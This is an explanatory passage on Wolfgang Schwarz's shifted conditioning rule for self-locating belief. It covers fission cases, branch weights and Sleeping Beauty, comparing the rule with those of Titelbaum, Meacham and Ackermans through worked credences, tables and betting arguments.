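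Shifted conditioning gives Olga the same answer if her second awakening is the next point at which she receives information. The two rules give different answers when the description that replaces "now" might fit a moment in the distant future. Suppose someone gives credence 0.01 to the theory from Schwarz's 2008 post, on which everyone has every possible experience exactly once. She thinks that if the theory is false, there is a 1% chance that she will ever have the exact experience E that she in fact has on Monday morning. If she describes the present as "the time when I have E", her new credence in the theory is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.50. E is the experience of an ordinary morning, and any other experience as unlikely as E would have raised her credence as much.

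Titelbaum's framework partly answers the objection. When two models of a story disagree, he trusts the one whose language includes the other's. Someone who is certain that it is Monday morning can add to her model's language the claim that E occurs on Monday morning. The theory does not make that claim especially likely, so the extra support disappears. The objection still applies to someone who cannot be certain of the date. The theory itself gives her a reason to doubt the date, since it allows E to occur centuries later, along with misleading memories of the previous day. Shifted conditioning gives the right answer in both cases because it depends on how likely E was to come next.

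Branching raises another problem. Suppose the universe branches at every coin toss, and you know that a certain coin is biased 100 to 1 but not in which direction. It lands heads. Schwarz points out that if your evidence is only that heads occurs at some time on some branch, you remain undecided about the bias, because heads was certain to occur on some branch whichever way the coin is biased.

Titelbaum developed his framework further in a 2013 book, *Quitting Certainties*, and Schwarz thinks this version may avoid these results. It lets an agent conditionalize on centred propositions that are certain not to change their truth-value. If the modeler treats the branches as separate possibilities from the outset, "I am on the branch where M occurs" is already true or false before the measurement. When the agent sees M, she can then condition on that claim, and not just on the claim that M occurs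 somewhere.

### Shifting by the time that seems to have passed

If an agent who follows a "pulling" rule is unsure how much time has passed, she spreads the credence of each old possibility over several later times. For example, if she was certain that it was Sunday and now thinks it 80% likely that one day has passed and 20% likely that two have, she gives credence 0.8 to Monday and 0.2 to Tuesday. Then she conditionalizes on her other evidence. Spohn's *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* also proposes two rules for how probabilities change through our inner sense of time. Schwarz criticizes the general approach, not Spohn in particular.

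The criticism is that a coma patient who should stay 90% confident that she slept for a week ends up about 91% confident that she slept for a day. The error arises when she conditionalizes on being awake. Her sense of time gives only a 1% probability to a week having passed, so the shift has moved 99% of her credence in the week possibilities to times when she would still be unconscious. Conditionalizing removes all of that credence, but only 10% of her credence in the day possibilities.

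The pulling rule treats the patient's sense of time as if it measured how strongly the feeling supports each interval. If she were 90 times as likely to have this feeling after a day as after a week, 91% would be the correct answer. But she was certain to have it in either case. A pulling rule can therefore fail for someone who knows that her sense of time is unreliable, even if it works well for people whose sense of time is reliable.

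Schwarz suspects that such rules appeal to people who imagine waking up with out-of-date credences and wondering how far to move them. That would be the right way to treat an expert's opinions, though even there conflicts can arise that no procedure fully resolves. For example, it may seem to you that you are ten metres north of the expert, while the expert is confident that nobody is standing there. But an agent's own previous credences already include her opinions about how long she will sleep, so she doesn't need a separate estimate.

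### When one agent becomes two

In Schwarz's example of fission, Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and send a signal from which other machines can rebuild it. If a fair coin lands heads, the signal will go only to Monday, and if it lands tails, to both moons. What should someone who wakes up on one of the moons believe?

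Here too, it makes no difference whether that person is Fred. Somebody designing intelligent amoebae that regularly split would face the same question about the offspring.

The 2012 rule gives no coherent answer, because every successor inherits the full credence of its predecessor. The heads possibility passes 1/2 to Heads-and-Monday, and the tails possibility passes 1/2 to each of Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday, so the credences add up to 3/2. Meacham found the same fault in the unmodified form of his own rule. Under that rule, an agent who knows she is about to split would become certain of being the first of the resulting people and also certain of being the second.

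His remedy is to scale the credences down within each possible world. Let W be the uncentred world that contains the centred world w. Then w receives

P₁(next w) × P₁(W) / Σ P₁(next v),

where v ranges over all the centred worlds in W. In a world without fission, the sum equals P₁(W) and nothing changes. In Fred's tails world the sum is 1, so each of the two successors gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The result is 1/2 for Heads-and-Monday and 1/4 for each of the others. (Schwarz states the rule in this form as a correction, with Meacham's agreement. The original formula gave some credence to positions that the new evidence excludes.)

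Meacham also considered scaling all the possibilities down together, which gives each of the three positions 1/3. He preferred the first method because of what he calls the Learning Principle, which requires an agent's present credence in any uncentred proposition to lie within the range of credences that the rule prescribes for her possible successors. Scaling everything together violates this principle because her credence in heads is certain to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, even if someone has told her beforehand exactly what she will experience on waking.

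### Dividing credence among successors

Schwarz proposed a different remedy in 2015. A possibility with several successors divides its credence among them, because "you can't bequeath more than you own". The transition probability τ_v(w) is the share of the credence in v that passes to w, and the shares for each v add up to 1. The shifted credence in w is the sum of what it inherits:

P₁⁺(w) = Σ_v P₁(v) · τ_v(w).

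The agent then conditionalizes on her evidence as before. When every centred world has exactly one successor, each transition probability is 0 or 1, and the rule is the same as the 2012 version. For Fred, an even split again gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Schwarz separates the two remedies with a case in which you might be any of three people in a single possible world, on planets X, Y and Z. You give each possibility credence 1/3. The person on Y is about to learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will split into two, one of whom will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday.

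| Position after the split | Meacham's rule | Schwarz's rule, even split |
|---|---|---|
| X, about to learn that it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| X, about to learn that it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Y, about to learn that it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Z, about to learn that it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Credence in X before learning the day | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Credence in X after learning the day | 1/2 | 1/3 |

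Under Meacham's rule, the four successors start with 1/3 each. These credences add up to 4/3, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives 1/4 each. So your credence that you are on planet X rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 whether you learn that it is Monday or Tuesday. Before the split, you would accept $2 for a ticket that pays $6 if you are on X. Afterwards, you would pay $3 to buy it back.

Meacham's rule does not violate his Learning Principle here, because the principle covers only uncentred propositions and "I am on planet X" is centred. He restricted the principle because beliefs about the time should change as time passes. But nobody in this story changes planets, so that reason does not apply. If the principle covered every proposition that is certain to keep its truth-value, Meacham's rule would violate it.

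Schwarz's rule conflicts with the principle that you should divide your credence equally among the positions in a world that fit your evidence. Once you have learned that it is Monday, the rule gives you credence 1/3 that you are on X and 2/3 that you are on Y, even if your evidence fits both positions equally well. Someone who finds the principle compelling may prefer Meacham's figures. Schwarz thinks the principle may still hold for an agent's initial probabilities, before she has any evidence, but not for the credences she reaches by updating.

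Both rules also have the odd consequence that Fred's credence in heads rises to 2/3 if he finds out that he is on Monday. Suppose that Tuesday is much farther away, and that Fred's successor on Monday tosses the coin. He knows that he is on Monday, so he is 2/3 confident that the fair coin in his hand will land heads. Changing the split does not avoid this kind of result, since his credence in heads exceeds 1/2 as long as the successor on Tuesday receives any share. Schwarz takes the case to show a neglected way in which rational credence can differ from known chance.

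### Where transition probabilities come from

Transition probabilities represent norms about what successors should believe before they have any relevant evidence, and are neither degrees of belief nor objective chances. An even split seems right for Fred. Schwarz allows uneven splits where one successor continues the original person to a higher degree, or where one is in a sceptical scenario, such as being a brain in a vat. Often a range of splits may be permissible.

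Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues more radically that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about one's position, and that in practice such credences only encode our goals. She draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which treating possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one describes them. If she is right, even Fred's equal split is optional. The formula for shifting would remain intact, but the rule would no longer give definite answers about fission.

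Many-worlds physicists assign each branch a weight, the squared modulus of its amplitude, and test their theories by treating the weights like chances. Schwarz's rule reproduces this practice if the transition probabilities equal the weights. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses, one giving a result O a weight of 0.2 and the other a weight of 0.6. After the shift, she has credence 0.1 that the first hypothesis is true and her branch has O, and 0.3 that the second is true and her branch has O. Observing O then raises her credence in the second hypothesis to 0.75. If the branch weights reflect the coin's bias of 100 to 1, seeing heads makes her about 99% confident that the bias is towards heads.

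The formula does not explain why the transition probabilities should equal the weights, and Schwarz leaves that question open. He doubts that this requirement is a basic norm of rationality, and he is also sceptical of attempts by David Deutsch and David Wallace to derive it from principles of rational decision.

An alternative is to avoid multiple successors by giving each possibility a single future, a view Schwarz calls Ockhamism after a position in the logic of time. Fred's tails possibility is then two possibilities from the start, one leading to Monday and the other to Tuesday. The 2012 rule works without modification, and the question is how Fred should divide his credence between these possibilities on Sunday, rather than how to divide it among successors later. The final credences are the same. Schwarz thinks this misrepresents Fred, who may know everything that will happen and so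 have nothing to be uncertain about. But the view allows Schwarz to extend his accuracy and betting arguments to fission.

### Adding up the bets

The extension depends on how one counts the winnings of several successors. On Sunday, Fred should accept a bet that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. His successors, still undecided about the coin, should accept one that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the total is −9 + 8 = −$1. If it lands tails, both successors take the second bet, and the total is 10 − 7 − 7 = −$4. Shifted conditioning therefore leads to a sure loss if all the results are added together.

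Counting in this way also undermines Schwarz's betting argument against the first rival. If there are many worlds, both successors of the person making the measurement win $2, and the total is −3 + 2 + 2 = +$1. Schwarz acknowledges this but prefers to follow one successor at a time, or to average their results using the transition probabilities. On either method, Fred comes out $3 ahead on tails. Schwarz treats accuracy the same way, since adding up errors would make the number of successors matter. He argues that a group of people who share a mistaken belief does not get closer to the truth because one of them leaves.

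He adds that Fred's bets concern only the coin, so if they discredited shifted conditioning, they would discredit ordinary conditionalization too. To show that they discredit neither, he imagines three separate people, A, B and C. A is offered Fred's Sunday bet, and B and C are each offered the successors' bet. Someone then forms a "group", which includes all three people if the coin lands tails, but only A and a random one of B and C if it lands heads. Each person should accept their bet if they care only about their own money, yet the group is certain to lose either $1 or $4.

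The analogy shows that a group of bettors can face a sure loss without any of them being irrational, but it may not settle Fred's case. B and C both exist and receive their offers however the coin lands, whereas Fred has a successor on Tuesday only if it lands tails. His successors may also care about each other. Accepting the second bet gains $8 in total on heads, when there is one successor, and loses $14 in total on tails, when there are two. A successor who cares about the total and expects any other successor to make the same choice should turn the bet down, which removes the sure loss.

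## What the rule says about Sleeping Beauty

Fred's story closely resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous among philosophers in 2000. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty their plans for the next two days, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both days, and on Monday night they reset her mind so that she wakes on Tuesday in exactly the same mental state as on Monday. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

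Thirders answer 1/3, and most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026). Halfers answer 1/2, but they disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers, who follow David Lewis, say it should rise to 2/3, while double halfers say it should stay at 1/2. Shifted conditioning, read as a diachronic norm, supports none of these views.

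### Certain that it is Monday

On Sunday, Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. Either way, she will next receive information on Monday morning, so the shift gives credence 1/2 to Heads-and-Monday and 1/2 to Tails-and-Monday. What she notices on waking, such as dim lighting or the hum of an air conditioner, was equally likely on heads and tails, so conditioning on it changes neither credence. She therefore has credence 1/2 in heads and is certain that it is Monday, a position Schwarz calls steadfast halfing.

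Suppose the coin landed tails and Beauty applies the rule again when she wakes on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. If the coin had landed heads, she would next have woken on Wednesday and remembered Monday. Conditioning on her lack of memories rules out heads, so she should become certain that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed tails.

The reset prevents this because it restores her beliefs along with the rest of her Monday state. If she follows the rule on Monday, she will wake on Tuesday certain that it is Monday. If the researchers had only erased her memories, she might have been able to follow the rule on both days, and Schwarz thinks that in that case she should. Many statements of the problem don't specify how much the researchers change.

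### The second-order version

Schwarz reported in 2015 that his 2012 paper had shown that the second-order version, which starts from Beauty's present beliefs about her earlier credences, supports thirding. Let m be her credence, on waking, that it is Monday. If it is Monday, her previous credences were Sunday's, and on Sunday her credence in heads given her present evidence was 1/2. If it is Tuesday, her previous credences were Monday's. On Monday she knew that she would next wake without memories of an earlier waking only if the coin had landed tails, so the corresponding credence was 0. Averaging the two figures gives

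P₂(Heads) = m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × 0 = m/2.

This equals 1/3 only if m is 2/3, and nothing so far requires that. A steadfast halfer, for whom m is 1, also satisfies the equation. Thirding follows if Beauty also considers Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails, because her credences in Tails-and-Monday (m/2) and Tails-and-Tuesday (1 − m) are equal only when m is 2/3. So the second-order version yields 1/3 only with a principle of indifference. Without that principle, it still rules out Lewisian halfing, which combines credence 1/2 in heads with credence 3/4 in Monday.

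Fred's case comes out differently. On either moon, his previous credences are Sunday's, so the second-order version gives him credence 1/2 in heads.

### Titelbaum's route to 1/3

Titelbaum's rule requires a description that picks out Beauty's present waking. To supply one, Schwarz supposed in 2008 that the two mornings differ slightly, perhaps because a dog barks on one of them. If the dog barks on exactly one morning, with Monday and Tuesday equally likely, Beauty is certain to hear it given tails and has an even chance of hearing it given heads. When she wakes and hears the bark, her credence in heads should, by Titelbaum's rule, equal her Sunday credence in heads given that she hears a bark at some waking, which is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

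If she hears no bark, the same calculation gives 1/3. Her credence in heads falls whether or not she hears a bark, much as confidence in many worlds rose after every measurement under the rules that update only uncentred beliefs. Under shifted conditioning, only the next waking matters. The probability of a bark at that waking was 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

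Schwarz also argued that Titelbaum's rule gives contradictory answers for Wednesday, when Beauty knows that the experiment is over and remembers exactly one waking. The rule gives 1/2 for heads when calculated from her Sunday credences, but it seemed to give 1/3 when calculated from her Monday credences, since her Wednesday evidence contains no clue about the coin.

In a comment of June 2009, Titelbaum showed that both calculations give 1/2. Suppose the lights dimmed during the waking that Beauty remembers. On Monday, she knew only that they had dimmed on a day when she was awake. On Wednesday, she also knows that this was her last waking of the experiment, which excludes Tails-and-Monday. Heads-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday remain, and a thirder gives them equal credence. Two days after Titelbaum's comment, Schwarz agreed that the inconsistency he had suspected did not arise.

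### Counting both awakenings as next

Schwarz has been a halfer since his first draft of March 2008, but his reasons have changed. The draft treated both tails awakenings as immediate successors of Beauty's Sunday state. As with Fred, splitting the probability of tails evenly between them gives 1/2 for Heads-and-Monday and 1/4 for each tails awakening.

A commenter named Robbie called this "a bit ad hoc", since Tuesday's Beauty seems to be the successor of Monday's. He imagined that Beauty gains a compassion for the poor on Monday that survives the loss of her memories. Her Tuesday state would then be hard to see as following directly from Sunday's. He also imagined that Beauty knows kidnappers will give her a pill when she is 80 if the coin lands tails, and that the pill will make her wake feeling just as she will tomorrow. He doubted that she should take such a distant awakening into account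 tomorrow.

Schwarz agreed that the concern was fair and replied that his answer depended on what the researchers do. If they only remove Beauty's memories of Monday, she should be certain of the right day each time she wakes. If they make her Tuesday state a perfect copy of her Monday state, her situation resembles that of someone who splits in two, with one of the resulting people travelling a day into the future.

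By 2015, Schwarz no longer claimed that his rule settled the Sleeping Beauty problem. He wrote that the answer depends on how someone should update when she may be unable to update in the best way, which the rule does not address. His 2025 paper, which grew out of a 2009 workshop talk, takes up that question.

### Averaging accuracy over awakenings

The 2025 paper treats Beauty as a non-ideal agent. No matter how she is disposed to update on Sunday night, the resulting credences will occur once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Schwarz calls the second case doxastic fission and proposes counting both occurrences equally when assessing the update. This gives a reason to treat Tuesday as a successor of Sunday. The kidnapping case remains awkward, because Beauty's awakening at 80 would seem to count too if the pill fully restored her earlier beliefs.

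Schwarz argues that what rationality requires of Beauty cannot depend on a coin toss whose outcome she doesn't know. So the fact that nobody interferes with her mind if the coin lands heads does not mean that she should simply follow shifted conditioning in that case. If the requirements did depend on the outcome, we would assess her update in the heads case by its accuracy in heads worlds alone, and the best update would make her certain of heads, even though she would be right only by luck.

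Schwarz averages the accuracy scores of the two tails awakenings, so each has weight 1/4 and the single heads awakening has weight 1/2. With any strictly proper accuracy measure, the best credences equal these weights. Beauty should therefore have credence 1/2 in heads and 3/4 that it is Monday. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, as Lewis held.

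Adding the scores instead gives each awakening weight 1/2. The best credences are then 1/3 each, and Beauty is a thirder. Under the squared penalty from Maria's newspaper example, averaging gives an expected penalty of 0.25 for credence 1/2 in heads and about 0.28 for credence 1/3. Adding gives about 0.38 and 0.33, so credence 1/3 now has the lower penalty.

Schwarz defends averaging by returning to the case of Fred. Adding would raise Fred's credence in tails to 2/3 even though he is ideally rational and learns nothing unexpected. This would violate the Reflection principle, on which one's credence in an uncentred proposition should equal the credence one expects to have later. But a thirder about Beauty can agree about Fred, as the second-order version shows. Schwarz notes that Fred's evidence arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, because he does not exist on Tuesday if the coin lands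 heads. The comparison with Fred therefore supports averaging for Beauty only if the same accuracy measure has to cover both cases.

He also objects that, if accuracy scores are positive, adding them makes splitting into many people with false beliefs better than remaining one person with accurate beliefs. If scores are negative, adding them favours one badly mistaken person over many accurate ones. This is a good reason not to use total accuracy to decide whether to split, but it is less relevant to Beauty. Her credences do not affect how often she wakes, so raising every score by the same amount would not change which credences are best.

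### Does the answer depend on Wednesday?

Ackermans found a more serious problem. In Schwarz's version of the story, Beauty loses her memories of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version she loses them either way, and in Elga's she loses her memories of every waking. If she has forgotten every earlier waking by Wednesday, her Wednesday beliefs also come directly from her Sunday state. Wednesday then counts as a successor and gets a share of the weight, even though she never confuses it with the other days.

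| Version | Successors if heads | Successors if tails | Credence in heads on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| Elga | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |
| Schwarz | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |

In Elga's version, for example, each heads successor has weight 1/4 and each tails successor 1/6. When Beauty wakes during the experiment, only Heads-and-Monday, Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday fit her evidence, so her credence in heads is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7.

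Ackermans also imagines that, after tails, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days, erase her memory each time, and tell her the date at once on all but the first two. Averaging over all the days gives those two almost no weight, so by the rule she should be about 99.9998% confident of heads when she wakes without being told the date. This is absurd, and Schwarz can't easily avoid it by ignoring successors with different evidence, because he counts them himself when he argues that Beauty should have credence 2/3 in heads if she learns that it is Monday as soon as she wakes.

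Ackermans suggests averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all three versions. But the answer then depends on small details of the case. If a dog barks on exactly one of the two mornings, Beauty can tell the tails awakenings apart, so each keeps its full weight and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. If she learns on waking that it is Monday, the revised rule gives 1/2, but if she learns it a minute later, it gives 2/3. Under Schwarz's original rule, neither the bark nor the timing of when she learns the day changes the answer.

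Ackermans has a further objection to the repaired rule. If accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care about how accurate her beliefs are after the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Giving that later stage equal weight, and measuring accuracy with the Brier score, lowers her waking credence in heads to about 0.42. Schwarz is inclined to think that an update should be judged by all the beliefs that follow from it, but says he has no general rule for this.

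Schwarz's *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* discusses another problem about Wednesday. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked what Beauty should believe once the experiment is over. The obvious answer seems to be a credence of 1/2 in Heads, but the reasoning that gave Titelbaum 1/2 gives a Lewisian halfer 2/3. Excluding Tails-and-Monday leaves credences of 1/2 in Heads and 1/4 in Tails, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

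Schwarz tentatively replies that Tails-and-Monday should not simply drop out. Beauty can expect to plan the same Wednesday credence at every waking, and this credence is equally likely to occur in a heads world and a tails world, so the best plan is a credence of 1/2. This argument works if she may treat her present choice as evidence about her choice at the other waking. If she may consider only what her choice causes, a comparison with betting suggests the same answer, but Schwarz is not sure how to show it directly.

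### The evidence for 1/3

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3. What she knows about the experiment equally supports all four combinations of coin result and day, and being awake rules out heads and Tuesday. The three remaining combinations each have probability 1/3.

Schwarz confirms the figure of 1/3 with a second calculation. Given that it is Monday, the evidence supports heads and tails equally. Given tails, it supports Monday and Tuesday equally, and given heads, Monday is certain. If h is the probability of heads, then h × 1 = (1 − h) × 1/2, so h is 1/3. Schwarz finds these arguments convincing but still holds that Beauty's credence should be 1/2, because rational credence also depends on earlier beliefs. He suspects that much of the dispute over Sleeping Beauty is really about evidentialism.

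The drawback of his position is clearest in a variant by Cian Dorr. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands heads, her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. On waking, she should give credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin result and day. If no memories return after a minute, she can rule out Heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Schwarz accepts this verdict but rejects the comparison with the original case. In Dorr's variant, Beauty's new credences will occur twice however the coin lands. So two people with the same evidence about the coin should have different credences in heads, 1/3 in the variant and 1/2 in the original, because one of them might have been awake for a minute on Tuesday. Anyone drawn to evidentialism will count this against his view.

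Ackermans argues for 1/3 using only principles that Lewisian halfers traditionally accept. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, whether or not the researchers are about to wake her. While dreaming, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Part of that credence is in Heads-and-Tuesday, which she can rule out once the researchers wake her. Her credence in heads must therefore fall below 1/2, and it falls to 1/3 if she gave each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4.

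This is a strong argument against Lewis, who thought Beauty learned nothing relevant from being awake. It does not apply to Schwarz's version of the story, because after heads Beauty would remember Monday during her Tuesday dream. But earlier writers seem to have considered this detail unimportant.

In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz also argues for 1/2 by comparing Beauty with someone who loses track of time. In his example, a noise will wake you at 2 am if either of two coin tosses lands heads, and otherwise at 3 am. On waking, you should be 3/4 confident that it is 2 am, just as a halfer is 3/4 confident that it is Monday. The comparison is weak because the noise wakes you only once, whereas Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails. Schwarz himself prefers to compare her case to fission.

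### Bets against thirders and halfers

A bookmaker can exploit a thirder with two bets. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, so she accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. On Monday, her credence in heads is 1/3, so she accepts a bet that costs $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails. She loses $1 however the coin lands.

If the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, the offer tells her the day. Schwarz therefore adapts an arrangement from Joseph Halpern in which Beauty can say "deal" at every waking. After heads, saying it costs her $9. After tails, she receives a single payment of $6 if she says it on both days. A thirder who considers only what her choice causes should say it if she is at least 3/4 confident that, given tails, she also says it at the other waking. The expected loss is then 1/3 × 9 = $3, and the expected gain is at least 2/3 × 3/4 × 6 = $3.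 If she accepts, she again loses $1 overall.

A Lewisian halfer is even easier to exploit. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that costs $7 on heads and pays $8 on tails. After the researchers tell her it is Monday, her credence in heads is 2/3, so she accepts a bet that pays $6 on heads and costs $9 on tails. She also loses $1 overall, whichever way the coin lands, and the bookmaker needs no special arrangement because she already knows the day.

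Schwarz concedes that halfers can be exploited through bets and that this shows that they depart from ideal rationality. He attributes this to the possible memory reset, since shifted conditioning would protect Beauty from such bets if she could follow it throughout the experiment. A thirder can give the same explanation, so the bets don't favour either side.
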